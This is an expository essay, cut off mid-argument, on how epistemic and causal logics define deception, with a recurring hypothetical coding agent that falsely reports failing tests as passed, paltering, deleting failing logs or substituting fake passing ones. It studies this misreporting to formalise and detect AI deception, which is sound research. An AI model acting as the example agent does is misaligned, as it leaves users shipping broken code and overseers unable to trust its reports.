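# Knowledge and causality in formal accounts of AI deception: what the logics can and cannot capture

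## What deception is, and what a logic must represent to describe it

Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. A formal account expresses that idea in a logic or a mathematical model, so that whether an act was deceptive follows from stated facts about who believed what and what caused what. Logicians wrote the earlier accounts to describe human speakers and software that trades or negotiates. Researchers now apply the same ideas to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data.

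Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, changes some code, runs the tests, and sees that several fail. It tells the user that all the tests passed. She believes the message and ships the buggy code. Let p be the proposition that all the tests pass, a the agent, and b the user. Philosophers disagree on whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, but it helps to begin by describing the agent as one would a human colleague who did the same thing.

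### The parts of the definition

According to the philosopher Thomas Carson, x deceives y about p when x intentionally causes y to believe p, p is false, and x does not believe that p is true. Recent formal work on AI builds on this definition, including *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). The traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets beside Carson's, is stricter because it requires the deceiver to know or believe that p is false. If the coding agent never ran the tests and has no view on how they would go, its message still gives the user a false belief that the agent had no grounds to give her. This is deception under Carson's definition but not under the traditional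 one. Carson's seems the better choice for software, since the user is no better off when the agent has no opinion than when it believes p is false.

Carson's sentence contains five requirements: the target believes p, p is false, something the deceiver did caused the belief, the deceiver intended to cause it, and the deceiver does not believe p. Changing the example one detail at a time shows what each one is for.

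Suppose the user opens the test log before shipping, sees the failures and doesn't believe the agent's message. The agent has lied but has deceived nobody, because deception requires the target to believe the falsehood.

Or suppose the agent opens yesterday's log by mistake and sees that the tests failed, although today they pass. Meaning to mislead the user, it writes that they passed, and the user believes something true. Something similar happens in Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators, so he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, not knowing that the man is actually there. Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive them about the hiding place.

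If the two logs are swapped, so that today's tests fail and the agent reads yesterday's clean log, it reports a pass in good faith. This is an honest mistake, but the user gets the same false belief from the same message as in the original case, and the agent again meant her to believe it. Only the agent's own belief differs. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. An observer who sees only the message and the test results can't tell the mistake from the lie, and this is also a problem for definitions. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that definitions of AI deception based on observable behaviour do not consistently separate deception from error.

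An accident can cause a false belief without any intention to deceive. Suppose the agent writes an accurate report, but the chat window cuts it off after the line listing the tests that passed, and the user takes that line for the whole result. The message causes a false belief that the agent does not share, although the agent was trying to tell her the truth. In Ward and colleagues' version, one submarine sends another the true position of a minefield, but noise garbles the signal. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article shaped much of the later debate, allow that deception can be unintentional. Carson and others use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional cases, and "deceive" only for intentional ones.

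Deception also requires a causal link between what the agent does and the user's false belief. Suppose the agent sends its false report but the user never reads it, because a colleague who remembers last week's build has already told her that the tests are fine. The agent intends to deceive her and she has the false belief it intended, but its report did not cause that belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) gives a similar case, in which an estate agent dresses to look like an expert in front of a customer whom a friend has already convinced.

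Parts like these are easy to lose on the way into symbols. Heidenreich reviewed the definitions of deception that logicians had written up to then and found that none of those in modal logic met all the conditions he had drawn from the philosophers. One, by Barry O'Neill, reads

$$I_a B_b p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge B_b p$$

or in words: a intends that b believe p, a believes that p is false, and b believes p. Nothing in the formula connects the intention to the belief, so it comes out true of the user whose colleague had already convinced her. It comes out true of Ibbieta as well, since it contains no requirement that p be false. Another definition, by Babak Firozabadi and colleagues, is $\neg B_a p \wedge E_a B_b p$, where $E_a$ means "a brings it about that". Here the causal link is present and the intention is gone, so the cut-off message would qualify. Carson's definition is a sensible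 standard to hold formal accounts to, but it would be wrong to suppose that they have all met it.

Some philosophers add that the deceiver must work through evidence. A man who makes his friend believe in English vampires by operating on his brain has not deceived him, but he has if he writes a book purporting to prove the vampires exist and gets his friend to read it. Carson also considers a definition that covers sustaining a false belief. Under this definition, if the user has thought since yesterday that the tests pass and was about to rerun them, an agent whose message leads her not to bother deceives her too. Chisholm and Feehan also count omissions, such as saying nothing about the failures to a user who takes silence for good news. They include keeping someone from a true belief, as when the agent deletes the log. The objection that lacking a true belief is different from being mistaken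 seems right here, since a person can have no idea what the capital of Estonia is without thinking it is Riga.

### Lying and deceiving

On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and nobody has to believe it. An attempt to deceive, however, counts as deception only if it succeeds, and it need not involve a statement. For example, a householder trying to catch a thief might pack a bag as though leaving on holiday.

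A deceiver who speaks can also deceive without saying anything false. Suppose the failures are all in the payments code and the agent writes, "The login tests all passed." The statement is true, but the agent intends the user to conclude that everything passed, and she does. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. All five requirements hold of p, although the agent never said p. A formal account that identifies deception by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker believed will therefore miss this case. It has to represent both the proposition the speaker utters and the one the target ends up believing.

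Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Carson describes a student who denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated. The student neither expects nor wants to convince the dean; he denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie. Others reply that because both men know the denial is false, the student is not vouching for it and so is not lying.

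A formal account doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can use simpler terms defined by what the agent says and believes. To *lie* is to say p while believing it false. To *bluff* is to say p while believing neither p nor its negation, as the agent does if it never ran the tests. *Truthful telling* is saying p while believing it true. Any of the three may or may not deceive.

### Knowledge and belief as sets of situations

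The usual way to represent belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the modern form. Someone who lacks information considers several situations possible, and rules some of them out as they learn more. They believe p when they have ruled out every situation in which p is false.

In symbols, $K_a p$ means that agent a knows p and $B_a p$ that a believes p. A model consists of a set of possible situations, a record of which propositions are true in each, and, for each agent, a relation R that links every situation to those the agent considers possible when in it. Then

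$$w \models B_a p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad w' \models p \text{ for every } w' \text{ with } w R_a w'$$

where $w \models p$ means that p is true in situation w. The clause for K is the same, with a relation of its own.

Two situations are enough to model the coding agent example. The tests pass in $w_1$ and fail in $w_2$, which is the actual situation. In $w_2$, the agent has read the log and considers only $w_2$ possible, while the user has read the message and considers only $w_1$ possible. In $w_1$, both consider only $w_1$ possible, because the message would have been true there. At $w_2$, then, p is false and $B_a \neg p$ holds, but $B_b p$ also holds, because p is true in the only situation the user considers possible. She is in error because she has ruled out the actual situation. If the agent had only deleted the log, the user in $w_2$ would still consider both situations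 possible and would believe neither p nor its negation, so she would be ignorant rather than in error.

Knowledge differs from belief in that an agent's actual situation is always compatible with what it knows, because no one can know something false. So if $K_b p$ is true in a situation, p is true there. Beliefs can be false, which in this framework means that they rule out the actual situation, as the user's do in $w_2$. The standard requirement on belief is only that at least one situation be compatible with everything the agent believes, which keeps it from believing a contradiction.

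A deceived person usually thinks she knows, and some logics that contain both operators turn out to forbid this. The trouble comes from three principles, each of them plausible taken alone: whatever an agent knows it also believes; beliefs are consistent; and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't (logicians call this negative introspection). Suppose the user believes that she knows p but does not know it. By negative introspection she knows that she doesn't know p. Since she believes whatever she knows, she believes that she doesn't know p. Now she believes both that she knows p and that she doesn't, which consistency rules out. Hence

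$$B_b K_b p \rightarrow K_b p$$

and because known things are true, nobody can falsely believe that she knows something. Frans Voorbraak pointed this out in 1993. Anyone who wants to describe a user who says "I know the tests passed, the agent told me" has to give up one of the three principles. Negative introspection is the obvious candidate, since failing to notice that one doesn't know is a large part of being wrong. Hintikka had rejected it for reasons of his own.

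The operators also nest. In $w_2$ the user believes that the agent believes the tests pass ($B_b B_a p$), because the only situation she considers is $w_1$, where the agent does believe it. Some deceivers aim only at the nested belief. Suppose a crime boss suspects that one of his men is a police informant, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the man to believe this, but wants him to believe that the boss does.

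Nesting also lets a logic describe a user who suspects the agent. She has read the failing log but can't tell whether the agent had read it. Representing this takes three situations. In the first, which is the actual one, the tests fail and the agent knows it from reading the log. In the second, the tests fail but the agent has not read the log, so it cannot rule out the third, in which the tests pass. The user cannot tell the first two apart. In the actual situation, both of them know that the tests fail, but the user does not know that the agent knows. If she now receives a message that the tests passed, she knows it is false but can't tell whether it is a lie. A list of test outcomes could not represent her uncertainty, because the first two situations have the same outcomes and differ only in what the agent knows.

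An agent in these models believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, however long the proof. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*, and the idealisation matters a good deal for deception. Suppose the user has read the source code and the tests and knows the rules of the programming language. Whether a simple test passes then follows from what she already knows, so in the model she knows the result and no message could fool her about it. Real users rely on the AI agent's report because they haven't worked the answer out. Hintikka and later logicians have proposed repairs, including "impossible" situations that contain a contradiction the believer has not noticed.

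### Causes as equations

The two-situation model has nothing in it about why the user believes p. It would be exactly the same if she had got the belief from her colleague. To represent the cause, most current work uses a structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each caused variable stating how its causes fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the method with a gas grill, where the knob and the igniter determine the flame and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. The coding agent needs about as many variables. Three have values that come from outside the model:

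- Code: 1 if the code is sound, 0 if it has a bug
- Honest: 1 if the agent reports what it saw, 0 if it reports a pass whatever it saw
- Check: 1 if the user reads the log herself, 0 if she doesn't

Four more have equations:

- Tests = Code
- Report = the larger of Tests and 1 − Honest
- Belief = Tests if Check is 1, and Report if Check is 0
- Ship = Belief

Tests is 1 if the tests pass, Report is 1 if the message says they passed, Belief is 1 if the user thinks they passed, and Ship is 1 if she ships the code. In the opening example, Code, Honest and Check are all 0. Working down the list, we find that Tests is 0. Report is the larger of 0 and 1, so it is 1. Because Check is 0, Belief equals Report, which is 1, and so Ship is 1.

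An intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. To make the agent report a failure, we replace the equation for Report with Report = 0 and leave every other equation alone. Tests is still 0. Belief copies Report and is now 0, so Ship is 0. This gives us a counterfactual, a statement about what would have been the case had something been different: if the agent had reported a failure, the user would not have shipped the code. Barbero, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking About Causation*, write such statements with the intervention in square brackets, here [Report = 0] Ship = 0.

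The intervention leaves Honest at 0 because it can change only the message and the variables downstream of it. By contrast, someone who only learned that the message announced a failure could infer that the agent was honest, since a dishonest agent never sends that message under the original equations. If we instead set Check to 1, the lie fails. Report stays at 1, but Belief drops to 0 because the user has seen the log.

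A simple counterfactual test for the causal link in Carson's definition often works, but it fails when another cause would have produced the same belief. The test counts the report as a cause of the belief if the user would not have held the belief without the report. Suppose a status page is stuck on green, and the user checks it only when the agent hasn't told her that the tests passed. Without the false report, she would have checked the page and believed p anyway, so under the test the agent did not deceive her, even though she believed p because of its report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that more than forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple analysis of causation in terms of counterfactuals. There are more refined analyses, many of which use structural equations, and what a formal account counts as deception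 can depend on which one it adopts.

The equations also leave out most of what the possible situations represented. Belief is a binary variable, so the model doesn't include what the user has ruled out or what she thinks the agent thinks. It also cannot distinguish a lying agent from one that opened the wrong log, because both produce Report = 1 when Tests = 0. One could add variables for what the agent read and what the user thinks it read, but each further layer of belief about belief would need its own variables and equations. Neither the equations nor the possible situations represent the agent's intention.

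Formal accounts of deception therefore have to combine belief and causality and include intention, which they do in three main ways. The first uses causal rules whose terms are statements about belief, so that an utterance can be the cause and a belief the effect. The second starts from what agents bring about by their choices. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and analyses deception through changes in a person's choices that result from changes in her beliefs. The third, from Ward and colleagues, places the agents in a causal game and defines belief and intention by how the agents behave.

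The three accounts differ in what they can express, what they assume about the deceiver, and how useful they are for examining a suspect system. The first test is whether an account can describe both an act that the target never discovers and the false belief it leaves her with. The second is whether an AI system has the mental states that the account ascribes to it. The third is whether the user, or an auditor acting for her, could apply the definition to the message and the logs and find out that the agent had deceived her.

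## Deception as a false belief caused by an utterance

Before they used causal rules, logicians modelled lies in two main ways. Some treated an announcement as an operation that turns one model of people's beliefs into another. Others described what the speaker believes and intends while speaking. Neither approach has a theory of causes, so looking at how far each gets helps show what causal rules are for.

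### How an announcement changes beliefs

The logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, sorts announcements by what the speaker believes beforehand. When agent a announces p, the announcement is

- truthful if $B_a p$
- a lie if $B_a \neg p$
- a bluff if $\neg(B_a p \vee B_a \neg p)$

A speaker with consistent beliefs always satisfies exactly one of these preconditions. None of them depends on whether p is true, so the agent that opened yesterday's clean log and reported a pass made a truthful announcement, even though what it reported was false. Van Ditmarsch considers also requiring that the hearer find p possible, but decides against it because a speaker may not know whether the hearer does and would be lying either way. He leaves the speaker's intention out of the model.

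Now for the hearer. Just before the message arrives there are two situations, $w_1$ where the tests pass and $w_2$ where they fail. The agent has read today's log, so in each situation it considers only that one possible. The user considers both possible. The announcement leaves the agent's relation alone and deletes from the user's relation every link to a situation in which the agent doesn't believe p:

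$$R'_a = R_a \qquad R'_b = R_b \cap (S \times [\![B_a p]\!])$$

Here S is the set of all situations, and $[\![B_a p]\!]$, the set of situations in which the agent believes p, contains only $w_1$. In the actual situation, $w_2$, the user therefore loses her link to $w_2$ and keeps her link to $w_1$. She now believes p and believes that the agent believes it, while the agent still believes ¬p. An event has thus produced the model of the deceived user from the previous section.

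The logic has separate axioms for the liar and the dupe. Write $[\text{lie}_a\, p]\psi$ for "after a lies that p, ψ holds" and $[\text{true}_a\, p]\psi$ for the same with a truthful announcement. Then

$$[\text{lie}_a\, p]B_b\psi \leftrightarrow (B_a\neg p \rightarrow B_b[\text{true}_a\, p]\psi)$$

After the lie, the user believes whatever she would have expected to hold after a truthful announcement, because she takes the lie for one. The agent's axiom has the lie on both sides because the agent knows it is lying.

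The speaker here is one of the agents in the model, which matters for representing lies and bluffs. In the simpler logic that van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues apply to lies in public life in *On the Logic of Lying*, an all-knowing outsider makes the announcement and everyone in the model accepts it. That logic can describe an agent's truthful report by having the outsider announce "the agent believes p". This doesn't work for a lie, because the agent also accepts the announcement and ends up believing its own lie as well as what it read in the log. The logic can't represent a bluff either, because an all-knowing outsider is never unsure whether p is true.

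Lies about beliefs work the same way, but telling one can make it true. Van Ditmarsch uses an old riddle in which Anne and Bill are each privately told a natural number and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, from which he learns only that hers isn't 0. Bill still can't tell whether she has 2 or 4, but he lies and says he knows. Anne was unsure whether he had 1 or 3. He would know by now if he had 1, so she believes him, wrongly concludes that he has 1, and announces that she knows his number. She could not have believed him if she had 4, so Bill can now work out that she has 2, which makes his claim true.

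If the user has already read the failing log when the message arrives, she considers only $w_2$ possible, and the update deletes that link and leaves her with none. By the definition of the belief operator, she then believes every proposition, including both p and ¬p. Van Ditmarsch keeps this *credulous* hearer as the basic case and gives two alternatives. A *sceptical* hearer ignores an announcement if she already believes the opposite, and otherwise accepts it. A *belief-revising* hearer always accepts it and gives up any earlier beliefs that conflict with it, which requires models that also rank situations by plausibility. Scepticism gets complicated with more than one hearer. A public announcement to two sceptical hearers splits into seven different actions, because one of them may find it believable when the other doesn't.

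In all three versions, the modeller decides beforehand what a message does to the user. Her relation changes in the same way for a truthful announcement, a lie and a bluff, and van Ditmarsch assumes that messages arrive instantly and without fail. So the logic shows what follows if the user is credulous, but it does not explain why the message changed her beliefs.

The update guarantees only that a credulous user will come to believe that the agent believes p, because it rules out only situations in which the agent doesn't believe p. She came to believe p itself only because the agent was right in both of the situations she considered, so her trust in the agent's competence was built into the choice of situations. If she also considers a third situation, in which the tests fail but the agent has misread the log and thinks they pass, her link to it survives the update. She then comes to believe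 that the agent is sincere, but not that the tests passed.

The logic also cannot express that the lie caused the belief. The formula $[\text{lie}_a\, p]B_b p$ is also true of a user who already believed p because a colleague told her. Comparing her beliefs before and after the message would detect a new belief, but would miss one she already held and would have lost without the message. For example, if she had been unsure whether the agent had read the log, the comparison would correctly show that the message left her belief in p unchanged but gave her a new false belief, that the agent thinks the tests pass.

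Updates can also describe deception without words. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) extends the method to what people see, using a magic trick called the French Drop. The magician seems to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it in her left. Hiding the coin in her palm is *dissimulation*, and miming the transfer is *simulation*. The logic has separate atoms for observing a fact, because people can have something in plain view without forming any belief about it. In these terms, a coding agent that deletes a failing log dissimulates. If it replaces that log with a fake passing one, it also simulates, and a user who opens the fake log forms a false belief without the agent telling her anything.

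### What the speaker intends

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, put intention back. Their logic has three operators: belief B, intention I, and communication, where $C_{ab}\,p$ means that a communicates p to b. Heidenreich gives the formulas for lying, bullshit and withholding information, from two earlier papers by members of the same group:

$$\text{Lie:}\quad C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a\neg p \wedge I_a B_b p$$

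$$\text{Bullshit:}\quad C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p \wedge \neg B_a\neg p$$

$$\text{Withholding:}\quad \neg C_{ab}\neg p \wedge B_a\neg p \wedge I_a B_b p$$

This is the only modal-logic definition of lying, among those Heidenreich reviewed, that met every condition he had taken from the philosophers. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for what van Ditmarsch calls bluffing. Here it requires no intention to convince anyone. For example, a consultant who is paid by the page may pad a report without caring whether the client believes it. Intentional bullshit, a stronger version, adds $I_a B_b p$. The withholding formula fits an agent that says nothing about the failures and hopes the user will assume the best. It is also true of every liar, since nobody in this logic communicates both p and ¬p.

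The group also defines half-truths, which cover the palter about the login tests. Let m be "the login tests all passed". The agent communicates m, believes it, and wants the user to believe it, but it also believes ¬p and wants her to believe p. What connects the two is the agent's view of how she reasons:

$$B_a B_b\big((m \wedge \neg B_b\neg p) \rightarrow p\big)$$

The agent thinks the user will take p to follow from m as long as she doesn't already believe ¬p. This is a default inference, which people draw unless they have information against it, as when they assume a bird can fly because nobody has mentioned that it's a penguin. Heidenreich points out that the same formula first appeared as a definition of deception and reappeared in 2012 under the name "half-truth". The new name fits better because the formula doesn't require the user to end up believing p.

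Sakama and colleagues formalise neither the effect of communication nor the change in the hearer's beliefs. They explain in a footnote that this is because sincerity depends only on the speaker. Update logics do include the effect, but they fix it by definition.

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, had already tried to describe the effect. They use the operator $E_a$, "a brings it about that", and a companion $F_a$, "a lets it be the case that", which covers states of affairs that a allows to continue. Following Chisholm and Feehan, they distinguish four things that can happen to the user. She may start believing p, go on believing it, stop believing ¬p, or never come to believe ¬p. The agent may bring about each of these by saying p or by failing to say ¬p, which makes eight forms of deception. As Heidenreich transcribes it, the ordinary case is

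$$B_a\neg p \wedge C_{ab}\,p \rightarrow E_a B_b p$$

If the arrow in this formula meant only an ordinary "if ... then", the formula would be true of any agent that keeps quiet, so the arrow has to mean more than that. Sakama and Caminada describe deception as a form of *nonmonotonic* causal reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, we conclude that the user believes the tests passed because the agent told her so, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that she had read the log.

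### Causal rules

*Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (Sakama, 2021) starts from the idea that deception is an act by which one person causes another to have a false belief. It expresses this in a logic with causal relations between what a speaker utters and what a hearer believes. The underlying formalism comes from *Nonmonotonic causal theories* (Giunchiglia et al., 2004), a paper about how to represent actions, including their indirect effects.

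A *causal rule* has the form $F \Leftarrow G$ and means that if G holds, there is a cause for F to hold. F is the head of the rule and G is the body. A causal theory is a set of such rules. Sergot and Craven, in *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+*, warn that $F \Leftarrow G$ does not mean that G is a cause of F, a distinction that matters a great deal for deception.

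What a theory implies depends on its models. A complete assignment assigns true or false to all its atoms, the basic statements from which the theory builds everything else. The heads of all the rules whose bodies are true under that assignment form the *reduct*, which contains everything that has a cause. The assignment is a *model* if it is the only one that makes everything in the reduct true. So a statement is true in a model exactly when it has a cause.

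Sergot and Craven illustrate this with a theory of three rules. Let q be "the agent says the tests passed" and r "the user believes they passed":

$$r \Leftarrow q \qquad q \Leftarrow q \qquad \neg q \Leftarrow \neg q$$

If a rule has the same formula on both sides, that formula needs no further cause when it holds, so the agent here is free to speak or stay silent. There are four assignments to check. If q and r are both true, the reduct is {q, r}, and only that assignment satisfies it, so it is a model. If q is true and r is false, the reduct is still {q, r}, which the assignment contradicts, so it is not a model. If q is false, the reduct is {¬q} whatever the value of r. This leaves r open, so neither assignment with q false is a model.

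So the theory has only one model, in which the agent speaks and the user believes it, because no rule would account for the user's *not* believing. Adding the rule $\neg r \Leftarrow \neg r$, which makes disbelief the default, gives the theory a second model, in which the agent says nothing and the user doesn't believe that the tests passed. In classical logic, adding a premise can never create a new model, as it does here. A theory of this kind needs rules that account for what doesn't happen as well as what does.

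### Deriving the user's false belief

Seven rules encode the opening example. The superscripts 0 and 1 mark beliefs before and after the message, $U_a p$ means that the agent tells the user p, and ⊤ is a condition that always holds.

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $\neg p \Leftarrow \top$ | There is a cause for the tests to fail |
| Log | $B_a^0\neg p \Leftarrow \neg p$ | If they fail, there is a cause for the agent to believe so, since it reads the log |
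| Message | $U_a p \Leftarrow \top$ | There is a cause for the agent to say they passed |
| Start | $\neg B_b^0 p \Leftarrow \top$ | There is a cause for the user to begin without believing p |
| Uptake | $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow U_a p$ | If the agent says p, there is a cause for the user to believe it afterwards |
| Keep | $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow B_b^1 p \wedge B_b^0 p$ | If she believed p before, she still does by default |
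| Lack | $\neg B_b^1 p \Leftarrow \neg B_b^1 p \wedge \neg B_b^0 p$ | If she didn't believe p before, she still doesn't by default |

The theory has five atoms, so there are 32 possible assignments. The Tests, Message and Start rules have no conditions, so their heads are in every reduct. These heads are that the tests fail, that the agent says they passed, and that the user initially doesn't believe they passed. Since the tests fail, the Log rule makes the agent believe that they fail. Since the agent says they passed, the Uptake rule makes the user believe that they passed.

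The default rules still need checking. Keep does not apply, because the user didn't believe p beforehand. Lack would apply only if she still didn't believe p afterwards. But an assignment in which she doesn't would put both $\neg B_b^1 p$ (from Lack) and $B_b^1 p$ (from Uptake) into the reduct, and no assignment can satisfy both. That leaves exactly one model:

$$\neg p, \quad B_a^0\neg p, \quad U_a p, \quad \neg B_b^0 p, \quad B_b^1 p$$

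The rules give one model, in which the tests fail, the agent believes that they fail but says that they passed, and the user comes to believe the lie. If we replace the Message rule with $\neg U_a p \Leftarrow \top$, so that the agent stays silent, there is again one model. In that model, the user does not have the false belief, by the Lack rule.

Giving the effect of the message its own rule has several advantages. Anyone can read and dispute the rule, and the same logic can model different hearers with different rules. If we add atoms for the user's belief that the tests fail, a sceptical hearer gets the Uptake rule $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow U_a p \wedge \neg B_b^0\neg p$. A belief-revising hearer keeps the original Uptake rule and gets another, $\neg B_b^1\neg p \Leftarrow U_a p$, which removes the old belief. The credulous hearer ends up with two contradictory beliefs but no longer believes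 everything. Hidden acts are also easy to model. The modeller adds an atom for deleting the log and writes no rule leading from it to anything the user believes. A computer can also do the derivation. An earlier paper along the same lines, *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama, 2017), translates causal theories of utterance and belief into logic programs, for which solvers exist.

The derivation assumes that the user is gullible but does not explain why. She believes the message because whoever wrote the theory included the Uptake rule. An update logic makes the same kind of assumption. The advantage of the causal theory is that the assumption is explicit and can be changed for one user at a time.

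### Kinds of deception

Sakama distinguishes deception by lying, by bluffing, by truthful telling and by omission, according to whether the speaker makes an utterance and whether the speaker believes it. The seven rules above describe deception by lying. The user's belief does not depend on the agent's, since the Uptake rule mentions only what the agent said. So if we drop the Log rule and give the agent no belief about whether p is true, the user still believes p, and the agent has deceived her by bluffing. Carson regards bluffing as a kind of lying, but Sakama classifies it as deception without lying.

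In deception by truthful telling, the agent believes what it says. Modelling a palter requires a rule from one proposition to another, $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow U_a m \wedge \neg B_b^0\neg p$, which turns the default inference in the half-truth formula into a causal rule. For example, the agent says only that the login tests passed, and the user comes to believe that all the tests passed. Comparing the agent's words with its beliefs would not reveal this deception. But if deceiving is just causing a false belief, the agent that opened the wrong log also deceives by truthful telling, although it made an honest mistake. The basic definition does not distinguish this agent from the palterer because it leaves out intention, which is added only later.

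For omission, silence goes into the body of a rule:

$$B_b^1 p \Leftarrow \neg U_a \neg p$$

If the agent doesn't say that the tests failed, there is a cause for the user to believe that they passed. This rule suits a team in which agents report only problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who require a statement for lying hold that nobody can lie by omission, so the agent's silence about failed tests would be deception but not a lie. Van Ditmarsch disagrees, arguing that one can lie by not giving a signal if everyone knows that the protocol calls for it. A causal theory can represent the deception whether or not it counts as a lie, because the body of a rule can be an utterance or the absence of one.

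Sakama then considers three further cases, including *intentional deception*, which adds the speaker's intent to deceive. Unlike attempted deception, it has to succeed, and it is the closest of these notions to Carson's definition. It distinguishes the palterer from the agent that read the wrong log, as long as the theory states what each intends.

In *indirect deception*, a false belief passes from one person to another. If the user honestly tells her manager what she believes, two more rules apply, one from her belief to her utterance and one from her utterance to the manager's belief. Sergot and Craven prove that causal rules chain, so $F \Leftarrow H$ follows from $F \Leftarrow G$ and $G \Leftarrow H$. A rule therefore leads directly from the agent's lie to the manager's false belief, and the same holds for any number of honest people in between.

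In *self-deception*, the speaker and hearer are the same person. This is puzzling because the person seems to believe both p and ¬p. Assigning times to the beliefs removes the puzzle if the old belief has gone by the time the new one arrives. If the person holds both at once, $B_a^1 p$ and $B_a^1\neg p$ are two atoms that are both true, and the theory still has a model unless it includes a rule against this. The standard logic of belief rules out such a pair, so causal rules seem the more natural tool for describing a person with contradictory beliefs.

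### Belief statements as atoms

That freedom has a drawback. In a model made of possible situations, one set of situations determines all of the user's beliefs. In the causal theory, $B_b^1 p$ is an atom, so the p inside it is just part of its name, and the logic does not interpret it separately.

Let s be the proposition that the payments tests pass, which follows from p. In a model of possible situations, a user who believes p also believes s, but nothing in the causal theory connects the two beliefs. If we add the atom $B_b^1 s$ without any rules for it, no reduct determines its value, so the theory has no model. If we make lack of belief the default, with $\neg B_b^1 s \Leftarrow \neg B_b^1 s$, the theory has one model, in which the user believes that all the tests passed but does not believe that the payments tests did. To correct this, we have to add the rule $B_b^1 s \Leftarrow B_b^1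 p$, and a similar rule for every other consequence that matters.

Introspection and beliefs about beliefs also need their own atoms and rules. The agent's belief that it believes ¬p needs one of each, and so does the user's belief that the agent believes p, which the update logic produced without an additional rule. This matters for deception because some liars, like the crime boss with the informant, care only about the nested belief. The two-situation model determines such beliefs at every depth, while a finite list of rules can cover them only to a finite depth.

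However, automatic closure also caused the problem of logical omniscience. With atoms, a user who has read the source code can still be wrong about the result of a simple test, because she draws only the inferences that have rules. Sakama and colleagues met the same difficulty in their logic of belief and intention, where a speaker also communicates everything that follows from what they say, and they set it aside as a fundamental feature of possible-situation models. For describing deception, adding inferences by hand is probably better than having too many, at least in a small example. With a real test suite and a user who reasons about what the agent is trying to do, the list of rules would soon become too long to manage.

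### When the user already believed it

The more serious difficulty is with the word "cause". In a causal theory, the user's belief has a cause if some rule supplies one. This differs from saying that she wouldn't have believed p without the message, since either claim can be true without the other.

Causal rules seem to handle backup causes better than the counterfactual test does. The user discussed earlier checks a status page that is stuck on green whenever the agent says nothing, so we add the rule $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow \neg U_a p$ to the seven. She would have believed p even if the agent hadn't lied, so by the counterfactual test the lie didn't cause her belief. But when the agent does lie, the body of the Uptake rule is true and the body of the status-page rule is false. Only the Uptake rule, which mentions the message, then supplies a cause for her belief, and that is surely the right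 answer.

Unfortunately, the logic doesn't let us rely on this. Sergot and Craven prove that two rules with the same head are equivalent to a single rule whose body joins theirs with "or". The rules for the message and the status page therefore amount to

$$B_b^1 p \Leftarrow U_a p \vee \neg U_a p$$

The body is always true, so this in turn is equivalent to $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow \top$, which doesn't mention the message. The two versions have the same models whatever other rules one adds to both, yet the lie appears to be responsible in only one of them.

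Sergot and Craven also show that one may add conditions to the body of a rule. Suppose a colleague is certain to convince the user that the tests passed, whatever the agent does, which we write as $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow \top$. Then $B_b^1 p \Leftarrow U_a p$ follows. This is the Uptake rule again, but here the user may never have opened the agent's message. The rule is true if it means that there is a cause for her to believe p if the agent says p, since the colleague is that cause, but false if it means that the agent's saying p causes her to believe it. A definition of deception therefore can't depend only on whether the theory entails some rule leading from the utterance to the belief. It has to refer to the rules as someone wrote them, and assume that each was meant to describe a real mechanism.

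Even that isn't enough when the user already believed p and reads the message. If the colleague spoke to her yesterday, the Start rule becomes $B_b^0 p \Leftarrow \top$, and the Uptake and Keep rules both supply a cause for her belief. If the agent stays silent, she still believes p because of the Keep rule. By the Uptake rule, the agent deceived her about the tests, but its message made no difference to what she believed about them.

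The obvious repair is to require that she did not believe p before the message, which is easy to state because the beliefs are dated. This gives a sensible result here: the agent lied to her but did not deceive her, because she already believed p. But the requirement also rules out deception in a case that looks much more like it. Suppose the user had believed p since yesterday but was about to rerun the tests, and the message persuaded her not to.

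Let R be "the user reruns the tests", and give both users the rule $\neg B_b^1 p \Leftarrow R \wedge \neg p$, so that a rerun would correct the error. The contented user has no plans to rerun anything, so for her we add

$$\neg R \Leftarrow \top$$

The doubtful user reruns the tests unless the agent tells her that they passed:

$$R \Leftarrow \neg U_a p \qquad \neg R \Leftarrow U_a p$$

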